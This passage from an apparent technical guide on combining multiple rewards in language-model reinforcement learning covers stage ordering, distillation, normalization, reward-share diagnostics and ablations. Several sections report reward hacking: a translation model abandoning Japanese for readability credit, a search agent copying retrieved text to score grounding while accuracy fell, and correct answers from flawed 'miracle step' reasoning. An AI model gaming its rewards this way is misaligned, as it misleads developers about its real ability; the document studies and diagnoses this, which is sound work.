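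DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training curve where the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. During those 400 steps, the run also continued to train on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, so this was a short joint phase at the end of training on checkable tasks. The right length would depend on the quality of the judge, so 400 steps won't necessarily suit other runs.

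Qwen's team measured how the later stages affected its 32-billion-parameter model. These are the scores with extended thinking turned on. IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions.

| Test | After reasoning stage | After fine-tuning | After general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
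| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The general stage improved chat and instruction following but slightly weakened maths and coding. Most of the loss on AIME came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, so the judged rewards can't have caused it. The team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks reduced the model's specialised abilities, and it accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model for images and text, for which the team again separated reasoning and general reinforcement learning.

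### NVIDIA's two opposite orders

Wang and colleagues instead started with a preference stage judged by a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Later stages covered progressively more specialised tasks. The table shows results for their 8-billion-parameter model at each stage.

| Test | Before | After preferences | After instructions | After maths | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
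| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.1 |

The preference stage raised the coding score by 10.5 points even though it included no competitive programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to less repetitive and wordy responses, which left more room to finish a solution within the length limit. The later stages kept most of the gain on Arena-Hard. The clearest drop was on IFEval, where the score fell by 20.7 points in the preference stage and then recovered when the policy was trained on instruction following.

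In early experiments, leaving maths prompts in the preference stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 per cent, presumably because the reward model judged maths less reliably than a program does. Reversing the preference and instruction stages gave "much worse results", though the team gives no figure. Going straight from the preference stage to maths made little difference to the maths training. These tests support parts of the order, but they don't compare the full sequence with joint training.

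An earlier reward can also continue into a later stage. For the version of the model that always reasons before answering, the instruction stage added the reward model's score to the instruction check, but only for responses that met every constraint. This hard gate was meant to preserve writing quality while the model learned to meet constraints such as word counts. The 8-billion-parameter version still lost 3.6 points on Arena-Hard.

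Yang and colleagues' 2026 recipe trains on instruction following before human preferences. They had found that instruction training could harm performance on preferences, while preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following. The 2025 model's IFEval score, by contrast, fell sharply after preference training.

Several changes could explain the difference. The new preference stage lasted about 30 steps instead of 800 and penalised the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Its judge reasoned about pairs of responses, whereas the old reward model scored each response separately. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves. An engineer who copies either sequence should therefore test every skill from earlier stages after each new one.

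They also combined multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage of about 70 steps, because these tasks had similar response lengths and grading times and the team saw no loss on its benchmarks. Mixing other tasks with long-document training harmed unrelated benchmarks, so the team gave long documents their own stage. This division seems sensible, but the three tasks that mixed well all had answers or formats that a program can check. The nearly 92,000 prompts from six fields in *K2-Think* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, were also checkable in this way. Neither recipe shows that checkable tasks mix equally well with judged ones.

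### Combining specialists by distillation

Specialist models can train in parallel, each with its own response limit and grader, but combining them into one model is difficult. Merging their weights takes little compute, but it made writing worse in the Huawei comparison. According to Li and colleagues, the AI company Cohere built its Command A model by alternating between training specialist models separately and merging them, then finished with preference training.

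Distillation is an alternative that uses the specialists as teachers. In the version that Yang and colleagues used, the model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of prompt calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(t)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each model gives to the token, given the text before it. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is −1.39. A good maths teacher could therefore support most of response C to the square-root problem and discourage only its sign error, whereas GRPO gives all of C's tokens the same advantage.

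Yang and colleagues placed distillation in the middle of their training sequence to restore skills that earlier stages had weakened. They used three earlier versions of the same model as teachers: one trained on preferences, one from the end of the multi-task stage, and, for maths, one from before any reinforcement learning. They chose the maths teacher because it was already strong and later training had shortened the model's reasoning.

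Distillation was also faster than preference training. In 52 steps, it raised the score on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and the score on its creative writing prompts from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. However, the 52 steps don't include training the preference teacher, so the comparison shows only that a skill can be copied quickly once a teacher has learned it.

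*Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a similar reduction in compute for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths and code. Distillation from a larger model reached 74.4 on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 in 17,920. Here too, someone had to train the larger model first, but a laboratory that releases several sizes of model can reuse it.

In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities and isn't trained on the judge's scores, so training doesn't reward it for finding new weaknesses in the judge. It can still learn to exploit the weaknesses that the teacher found. A team can reduce this risk by saving many checkpoints of each specialist and distilling from one saved before the specialist's responses began to get worse.

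Training specialists separately and then combining them has become more common in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon were both built this way. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a report on a model for robots, describes specialists trained with rule-based and model-based rewards and then distilled into one policy. None of these examples shows that a joint run with the same effort would have produced a worse model.

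### A small test of the data mix

The HERO results from Tao and colleagues also show that the choice of training problems can matter within mathematics. On checkable tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 62.0 after training on easily checked problems, 56.8 after training on hard-to-verify ones and 58.8 after training on a half-and-half mix. The three training sets ranked in the same order on the hard-to-verify tests, so training on problems similar to those in the test did not always give the best score.

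The ranking didn't hold for the weaker OctoThinker-8B. Trained on the same three sets, it averaged 40.1, 41.0 and 40.2 on checkable tests. Training on the hard-to-verify problems also gave the best results on the hard-to-verify tests. The best data mix for one model may therefore not be best for another.

Every training set contained 2,000 problems, so the mixed set had only half as many easily checked problems as the set made up entirely of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower after training on the mixed set because there were fewer of these problems or because the hard-to-verify ones interfered. A clearer test would keep all 2,000 easily checked problems and add 1,000 hard-to-verify ones.

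Mixing in easily checked problems made the biggest difference when the answer check was the only reward. On Qwen3-4B-Base, replacing half of the hard-to-verify problems with easily checked ones raised the average score on the checkable tests from 47.4 to 56.1, probably because more groups then contained an answer that the check accepted. The reward model's results are less useful here because Tao and colleagues list identical scores for it on all four checkable tests after hard-to-verify and mixed training, which suggests a copying error.

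### How reward ranges affect a mixed batch

When tasks are trained together, the graders' scales can change how much each task influences training. Suppose a batch contains one maths problem and one request for advice, with four responses to each. The maths responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the answer check, and the judge scores the advice 8, 8, 4 and 4 out of 10. The table shows the advantages under four rules.

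| Baseline and divisor | Correct maths | Wrong maths | Better advice | Weaker advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Group mean, no division | +0.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | +0.34 | −0.34 | +1.37 | −1.37 |
| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | −0.72 | −1.04 | +1.53 | +0.24 |

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, which removes the difference in range and gives both prompts the same influence. Without this division, the advice prompt has four times the influence of the maths prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch shrinks all the advantages but leaves that ratio at four. If the judge had scored from 0 to 1, its advantages without the division would be ±0.20, and the maths prompt would have two and a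 half times the influence of the advice prompt.

The last rule is much worse, because it compares maths answers with advice. The average reward in the batch is 3.25, which no maths answer can reach. Training would discourage correct maths answers and reinforce the weaker advice. Any batch-wide normalization needs a baseline for each prompt first. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the second network supplies this baseline. Early in training, it may not have learned that advice earns higher scores than maths, so part of this error could return.

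But GRPO also enlarges small differences in joint runs. If the judge had scored the advice 6.1, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.9, the advantages would still be ±1, the same as for right and wrong maths answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, they would be ±0.10.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which trains image-reading models to avoid hallucinations, describes a reward that weights some questions more heavily than others. One version subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation, which would have cancelled those weights, as it cancels HERO's prompt weight.

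A compromise is to divide all of a task's advantages by one fixed value, the typical standard deviation for that task. If this value is 0.5 for the maths problems and 2 for the advice, both original groups would get advantages of ±1, while the nearly tied advice would get only ±0.05.

### Choosing the sampling ratio

Once the advantages are on a similar scale, the main way to control a task's influence is to change its number of prompts. But a task with half of the prompts can have less than half of the influence. Suppose a batch has 64 maths problems and 64 requests for advice, with a group of responses to each. If 60 per cent of the maths problems get responses that are all right or all wrong, only about 26 maths groups affect the update. Nearly all 64 advice groups affect it, because a judge's scores rarely tie exactly. Maths then supplies only about 29 per cent of the groups that affect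 the update.

For both tasks to produce the same number of informative groups, maths would have to make up 71 per cent of the prompts. That share will change during training. As the policy learns to solve more maths problems on every attempt, fewer of them produce a signal, so the judge has more influence on training even if the mix of prompts stays the same.

Discarding uninformative groups, as DAPO does, can reduce or worsen the imbalance between tasks, depending on how the training code replaces them. If it replaces a discarded maths problem with a random prompt from the whole pool, a request for advice is more likely to pass the filter than another maths problem, so the batch tends to end up with more advice than intended. Drawing the replacement from the same task keeps the intended ratio.

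Response length also matters, because NVIDIA's recipes, like DAPO, average the update over all tokens. If maths responses average 9,000 tokens and advice responses 1,000, an informative maths group has nine times the weight of an informative advice group. In the batch above, the 26 maths groups would account for about 79 per cent of the update's tokens, compared with 29 per cent if all responses were the same length. Averaging within each response first would remove this effect.

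Li and colleagues mixed tasks in proportion to dataset size, so writing made up about 18 per cent of the examples in their joint run. Yang and colleagues chose roughly 55 per cent science questions, 30 per cent tool use and 15 per cent structured output for their multi-task stage. These percentages don't measure how much each task contributed to the updates. To find that out, an engineer can log the number of informative groups, their token count and the average size of their advantages for each task, and then adjust the sampling ratio as those numbers change.

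## Finding out which reward the model is learning from

A run's total reward can rise while only one of its components improves. The total doesn't show whether the policy is solving more problems, explaining its work better or only following the required format. To find out, an engineer can log each reward separately, retrain with one reward removed at a time, vary the weights, and test each resulting model on measures that aren't part of the reward.

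Logging takes almost no extra work, because the graders have already produced the scores. For each reward, the most useful figures are its average, its standard deviation within groups and the share of groups in which it varies. These should be computed from the raw scores, before any weighting, gating or normalization, so the curves stay comparable when those steps change.

For agents, it also helps to log behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. In some of Verma's failed runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma treats 1.5 times the usual number as an alarm, but this threshold is based on only a few runs.

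### Measuring each reward's share

A reward's weight multiplied by its standard deviation is a good first estimate of its influence, but it ignores overlap with the other rewards. A fuller measure is the reward's share of the total's variance. If $r_k$ is reward $k$ after weighting and $R$ is the total for the same response, then within a group

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

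The shares always add up to 100 per cent. They also describe the GRPO update directly, because the average squared advantage in a group is 1 and each reward's share is the amount it contributes to that average.

In the group of four, the rubric's variance on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.0675, its covariance with the answer check is 0.025, and the total's variance is 0.3675. On the 0-to-10 scale, the corresponding figures are 6.75, 0.25 and 7.5. The rubric's share is therefore

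$$\frac{0.0675 + 0.025}{0.3675} = 25\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{6.75 + 0.25}{7.5} = 93\%$$

The answer check has the remaining 75 or 7 per cent. Between and below these two scales, the share changes as follows:

| Points for a perfect rubric score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric's share | 4% | 10% | 25% | 52% | 77% | 93% |

Doubling the rubric's weight from 0.5 to 1 multiplies its share of the total variance by 2.5, because variance grows with the square of the weight. The rubric's share passes half at about the weight where training starts to reinforce C, the polished wrong answer.

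*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a closely related quantity, the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage. A reward's share is this correlation multiplied by the ratio of the reward's standard deviation to the total reward's standard deviation. For the rubric on the 0-to-1 scale, the share is 0.59 × 0.43, or 25 per cent again.

How to average shares over a batch depends on the algorithm. Suppose a second group has the same rubric scores but four wrong answers, so the rubric's share there is 100 per cent. GRPO gives the two groups equal weight, so the rubric's average share is 63 per cent. If the training code subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, groups with more variance count for more. The average share is then the sum of the covariances over both groups divided by the sum of the variances, which is 37 per cent.

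### Where the share can mislead

A reward with a share of zero can still change the update. In the group of four, only B misses the one-point bonus for short responses, and the bonus has a covariance of exactly zero with the total reward. By this measure, the answer check has 83 per cent of the influence, the rubric has 17 per cent and the length bonus has none. Yet adding the bonus lowers B's advantage from +1.24 to 0.

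The share is zero because the bonus worked against the other rewards, cancelling B's lead without adding a ranking of its own. A reward that opposes the others more weakly can even have a negative share. It's therefore worth recomputing the advantages from the logged scores with each reward left out in turn, to see which responses change sign. This needs no retraining.

A large share can also be mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a simple problem in which a policy chose among 50 options and received three rewards. All three favoured the same options on average, but the first had random noise with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.1 for the third. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the less noisy rewards because the noise in the first outweighed them. Noise in a judge's scores can outweigh other rewards in the same way. An engineer can test for this by having the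 judge score a few hundred responses twice. If the two scores for one response differ about as much as the scores of different responses, much of the rubric's share is noise.

### A translation model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also studied a case where the reward with more variance measures a real but secondary goal. They trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimated how well the translation matched a reference. The other scored how easy the Japanese was to read, and its standard deviation was consistently larger in the training curves they plot.

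With ordinary GRPO, readability rose and translation accuracy fell in all three models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy, measured by BLEURT, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One output was an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the training, compared each trained model's outputs with the untrained model's. It preferred the GRPO-trained Llama only 35.6 per cent of the time, but a version trained with separately normalized rewards 68.8 per cent of the time. For the Japanese model Sarashina, it preferred the GRPO version 66.0 per cent of the time, even though that model's BLEURT score had also fallen. If one reward dominates in the logs, that is a reason to check the outputs, but not enough to conclude that the model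 got worse.

### Removing one reward at a time

A reward's share describes its influence on a single update. To find out how a reward affects the finished model, an engineer has to train without it. The comparison run should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, random seeds and number of steps. The grader for the removed reward should keep scoring responses, with its weight set to zero, so that the engineer can see whether the quality it measures declines without the reward. A run that removes the rubric has to keep the format reward, since the format reward alone can raise maths scores.

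Removing one reward increases the influence of the others. Without the rubric, the answer check's share in the group of four rises from 75 to 100 per cent, and A's advantage rises from +0.58 to +1.00. If accuracy then improves, the rubric may have been pushing the policy away from correct answers, or it may only have been weakening the answer check's effect. A control run with shuffled rubric scores helps distinguish between these explanations.

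Overlapping rewards cause the opposite problem, because removing one has little effect while another still does the same job. In SRaR, for example, Xie and colleagues trained models with only the criteria for standard reasoning, only those for errors, or only those for unusually good ideas. These models averaged 71.39, 71.97 and 70.89, against 72.53 with all three kinds. Dropping any two kinds lowered the average by at most 1.64 points, yet each kind alone did better than DAPO's 67.26. Removing only one kind at a time could therefore have made all three look unnecessary.

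It's therefore best to train with each reward alone as well as with each one removed. Five rewards would take eleven runs, including one with all five, or 33 with three seeds each. A team that can't do that many could start with the rewards that have the largest shares and those whose removal flips the sign of the most logged advantages. A reward can also be removed in part, as when Tao's team switched off HERO's ranking in one band at a time.

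Few reports from 2026 include a full set of these experiments, but several change one term.

- **Answer check replaced by a rubric.** *APTER* (2026) keeps the GRPO settings fixed and changes only the reward. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 37.75 with the answer check to 41.63 with rubrics written for each question, and the rubrics also did better on two other maths benchmarks. Because one reward replaced the other, the result doesn't show what they would do together.
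- **Length penalty added to a rubric.** In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), rubric training raised a fine-tuned model's score on CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6. With a length penalty as well, the score was 20.91, so the penalty cost more than the whole gain from the rubric.
- **Format reward removed.** *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a judge instead of a policy. The judge's score fell from 74.8 to 72.6, or from 76.2 to 75.5 when it took a vote over five judgments. The format reward seems to have stopped the judge from skipping criteria.

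The length result also shows that a penalty can overshoot. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000. The model's reasoning averaged 10,481 tokens without the penalty and 4,012 with it, about half the length at which the penalty starts.

### The easier reward improves first

Liu and colleagues logged correctness and length separately when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths. Staying under 4,000 tokens was much easier to learn than solving the problems. With both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then rose past its earlier level with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and declined again after about 400 steps.

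The average length reward stayed nearly perfect throughout that late decline, but the longest response in each batch grew sharply under GRPO. An average close to its maximum can hide a few extreme responses, so engineers should log the extremes too.

The team then tried to make length matter less by training the 7-billion-parameter version with length weights from 1 down to 0.25, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Each figure below is the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens, which was 85.6 per cent before training. Under the conditioned reward, a response earns credit for brevity only when its answer is correct.

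| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the weight barely changed how often responses were long. Cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect, but over 95 per cent of responses were still short. Accuracy was somewhat more sensitive to the weight. Under GRPO, it rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, but remained below the untrained model's 55.4 per cent.

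This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. GDPO keeps the weight in such groups, so the more likely reason there is that the runs were long enough for the policy to learn the easy reward despite its lower weight. A reward that the policy can master in 100 steps at full weight may take 200 at half weight, and these runs lasted 500.

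Conditioning removes the length reward from groups in which every answer is wrong, and changing the weights then had more of the intended effect. Under GRPO, each cut in the length reward's weight led to more long responses, and accuracy rose from 53.3 to 56.8 per cent. Under GDPO, the share of long responses rose less steadily than the team's description suggests. On AIME, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, but on the easier MATH problems the share rose more gradually, from 1.4 to 5.1 per cent.

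The coding experiments by Hu and colleagues show the same pattern with different rewards. Passing every test had a weight of 0.60, and running without errors had 0.25. After GRPO training, the smallest model's programs ran without errors on 200 of 228 test problems, up from 140. The number that passed every test rose only from four to seven. Almost all the visible improvement came from the reward for running without errors, even though it had less than half the weight, because a very small model can learn to write valid code long before it can solve the problems.

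A model doesn't always learn from the easiest reward, though, because even an easy reward needs a large enough share of the training signal to affect the updates. The tool-calling model that Liu and colleagues trained without dividing by the standard deviation never learned its format, even though a fixed layout should be easier to learn than choosing the right function.

### Checkable criteria and soft ones

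*Rubric as Reward*, a study of logical reasoning with a title very close to that of Gunjal's paper, compares five reward conditions on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Programs can check three of the rubric's criteria: the answer, the format, and the validity of each step, which the logic solver Z3 verifies. The other two criteria, whether the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, need judgment.

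The test contained 166 hard problems from two logic datasets. The best condition rewarded the checkable criteria as separate rubric items and reached 51.8 per cent accuracy, 6.6 points above the baseline, or 86 correct answers instead of 75. The standard error of a single score on 166 problems is about 4 points, and picking the best of five conditions tends to exaggerate its lead, so the real gain could be much smaller, or the result could be due to chance.

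The scores on individual criteria are more informative. Conditions with almost the same accuracy produced reasoning of noticeably different quality, and training raised scores on the checkable criteria while scores on the soft ones fell. The study calls this an "optimization tax". It can happen even when no two rewards compete, because a reward that covers only what a program can check doesn't drop when other qualities get worse. An engineer who logged only accuracy wouldn't see the decline.

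*Rubric as Reward* also reports that separate criteria worked better than one combined score built from the same checks. But if the criteria are simply added with the same weights, GRPO computes the same advantages whether they are coded as one reward or three. The difference must come from how the two versions gave partial credit, or from chance.

*Logic-Verified GRPO* uses the same base model and datasets to test two versions of GRPO, which each improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points over the baseline. The version that gave graded credit for each verified step was also much better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Here too, the two rewards would have looked nearly equivalent if only accuracy had been measured.

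For open-ended tasks, the outside measure can be a count of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from responses during rubric training and found that both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including content, so the scores didn't reflect the added mistakes.

### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

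Before Verma gated the search agent's reward on correctness, the reward was a sum of F1, a grounding score and three penalties, each of which counted whether or not the answer was right. The grounding score measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages.

At step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged 26.8 per cent. By step 1,000, the training score was near 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the tight length limit wasn't the underlying cause.

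Verma says the agent learned to look busy and well grounded without being correct. Its logged behaviour suggests a simpler strategy of searching once and copying from the results. At step 1,000, grounding was about 88 per cent and the agent made only about one search per question. A single search keeps the penalties low, and copied words earn grounding credit even if they answer the wrong question. This is an inference, because Verma's timeline doesn't break the score into its five terms. Logging each term's share would have shown whether it is right.

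Verma then changed the reward structure and training method in four separate runs. The full version used the gate with Clip-Cov, which controls updates token by token to keep the policy exploring.

| Change from the full version | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Searched excessively and collapsed; stopped around step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Kept training, but did worse and declined |
| No Clip-Cov | Kept training, but erratically, and got worse at questions needing several searches |
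| Gate of constant strength | Worst of the four |

These runs are evidence for using the gate rather than the plain sum. They don't show which of the other four rewards prevented the collapse, because the F1-only run removed them all at once. Verma argues that the extra rewards helped because several unrelated rewards rarely stop varying at the same time, so the policy nearly always has something to learn from. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a fact-checking agent, makes a similar argument mathematically and reports that its starting policy made format errors in 28 per cent of responses. Such errors keep the rewards varying early in training, but the policy can learn only format from that variation alone.

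Verma's experiments to find which reward matters are unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, and Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250. The run without the redundancy penalty hadn't started, and Verma doesn't list a run without the penalty for malformed calls. Verma thinks grounding is probably essential, but the memory failure is poor evidence for that.

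All the evidence in this case comes from one practitioner's single runs, and the evaluations disagree. The best model's average is 30.8 per cent in one file and 23.1 per cent in another, both with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9. Early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If the fall was measured that way on six datasets, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points. The later collapse makes it likely that something went wrong, but the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

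### What decides which reward dominates

A reward's influence on one update depends on its variance and correlation, and the share captures both. The curves show how that influence changes over a run, which depends on how easy the reward is to earn and when it saturates.

A fully saturated reward has no influence, because subtracting the group's mean removes it, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) also proves.

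A nearly saturated reward is more troublesome, because separate normalization turns a lone format error in a group of sixteen into a score of −3.87. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce each reward's weight as its average approaches its maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Here $s_k$ is the reward's average in the current batch, rescaled to run from 0 at the reward's minimum to 1 at its maximum, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\gamma = 1$ and $s_k = 0.99$, the format error contributes −0.04 instead of −3.87.

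The test used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and brevity. The length reward began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. The comparison included *SAW* (2026), which adjusts the weights according to how much each reward varies. Each trained method had two or three seeds, and the average covers four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
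|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 8.3 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 22.2 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 25.6 | 855 |
| Saturation-based weights, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9 | 28.3 | 856 |

The saturation-based weights gave the highest average score among the trained models, but their lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between seeds. Scores on AIME, where problems need long reasoning, fell sharply under every method. Reweighting reduced the damage from the length reward but did not eliminate it.

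The method also assumes that a low average means room for improvement, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. If a strict judge never gives more than 0.6, the rubric will always seem to have at least 40 per cent left to gain and will keep much of its weight. When every reward eventually saturates, reweighting may only change how quickly the model learns. On a tool-calling task, *SAW* reports faster early progress on format but similar final rewards.

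Correlation matters most when a designer adds more rewards. With separate normalization and equal weights, the answer check and the rubric each have a 50 per cent share in the group of four. Splitting the rubric into two identical scores cuts the answer check's share to 24 per cent, even though its weight stays the same.

These causes call for different remedies:

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | What to try |
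|---|---|---|
| One reward has a large share from the first step | Large scale or noisy scores | Rescale it, and have the judge score some responses twice |
| One reward rises quickly while correctness falls | It is easier to earn | Pay it only for correct answers |
| A reward is near its maximum but still has a large share | Normalization amplifies rare failures | Lower its weight as it saturates, or stop dividing by its standard deviation |
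| Correctness loses share when a new reward is added | The new reward overlaps with an old one | Merge the two before normalizing |

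## Using disagreement between judge and answer check as a warning

A run with both a judge and an answer check grades every checkable response twice. When the two grades differ, either one grader has made a mistake or the two are measuring different things. Sorting responses by both grades can reveal problems that an average reward hides.

If a rubric score of 0.7 or more counts as a pass, each of the four responses to the square-root problem falls into a different cell.

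| | Check accepts the answer | Check rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes the response** | B. Usually a sound solution, though both graders can be wrong | C. The check missed a correct answer, the style fooled the judge, or the rubric omits what went wrong |
| **Judge fails the response** | A. A lucky or memorized answer, a check that accepts too much, or a sound solution that the rubric undervalues | D. Usually a bad solution |

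C is in its cell even though neither grader made a mistake. The judge correctly credited C's quadratic and explanation, and no criterion covers the sign error in the last line. To find the cause of such a case, an engineer can first compare the answer with the reference by hand. If the two are equivalent, the check is at fault. If the answer is wrong, the engineer can look for a criterion that the mistake violates. Either the judge missed that violation, or no such criterion exists and the rubric has a gap.

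A is a different kind of false alarm. Its answer is correct and its method is sound, but it scores low because it skips steps. A low score on a correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the answer was lucky.

The comparison works best when the judge's score doesn't depend on the final answer. In 100 solutions from SRaR's training, Xie and colleagues found that correct ones met 74.2 per cent of the criteria for standard reasoning and wrong ones met 24.7 per cent. Part of that gap arises because some criteria reward the final answer itself. One of their sample rubrics, for a problem whose answer is 10, gives credit for stating that $xy + 1/(xy) = 10$. Leaving out such criteria when filling in the table makes the judge's score more independent of the answer check.

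### Right answers with wrong steps

The same team's step-by-step audit, introduced earlier, also gives an idea of how full each cell can be. It covered solutions from Qwen3-8B before any rubric training, and these are the counts for the 997 in the results:

| | All steps right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 194 | 194 |
| **Wrong answer** | 18 | 591 |

Half of the correct answers came from solutions with at least one wrong step. These 194 flawed solutions contained 350 wrong steps, an average of 1.8 out of 4.7 steps per solution.

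The true share of flawed solutions may be lower than half. Correct answers took about five steps on average, so a judge that flagged 5 per cent of sound steps as wrong would find a fault in 23 per cent of perfect solutions. Human annotators agreed with Xie and colleagues' rubric judge on 89.3 per cent of 664 criteria, but marking steps right or wrong is a different task. The step judge also saw the correct answer, which could have made it more likely to fault steps that did not lead towards it.

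The judge found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions that the answer check marked wrong. This is odd, because a complete chain of correct steps should end in a correct answer. Either the judge missed an error, the check misread the answer, or the solution stopped early. An engineer could read all 18.

In a smaller test, three models each answered the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition once. One response from the model trained with a single rubric reward had no readable steps, so that model's row adds up to 29.

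| Model | Right answer, sound steps | Right answer, wrong step | Wrong answer, sound steps | Wrong answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 4 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| One rubric-based reward per response | 10 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| SRaR | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

Xie and colleagues define the faithful reasoning rate as the share of responses with both a right answer and sound steps. It was 46.7 per cent for SRaR and 34.5 per cent for the single rubric reward, a difference of four problems. They stress that none of SRaR's correct answers had a wrong step. But with only 14 correct answers, the true share of correct answers with a wrong step could still be as high as 19 per cent.

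Across the three models, only 2 of 30 correct AIME answers had a wrong step, compared with half of the correct answers in the audit. AIME problems may be harder to get right by luck, and the rubric training that two of the three models had received may also have helped. Because the normal disagreement rate can differ this much, an engineer has to measure it on their own problems before training starts.

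### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on answer correctness alone, and four annotators helped sort the solutions that had correct answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
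|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and claiming a rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing $x = 1003$ after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case needed | 18 |
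| Irrelevant error | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

The types of flaw aren't equally worrying. A neglected precondition is often a gap in rigour, while a miracle step suggests that the answer didn't come from the written reasoning at all. To investigate this, the team made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 per cent of problems with other flaws.

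Mang and colleagues think memorization from pretraining probably contributes, but they describe the evidence as correlational. With 64 guesses, a model may also find the right answer by chance or by using cues in the question to narrow it down. Changing the numbers in a problem would be a stronger test of memorization, because a memorized answer would then be wrong.

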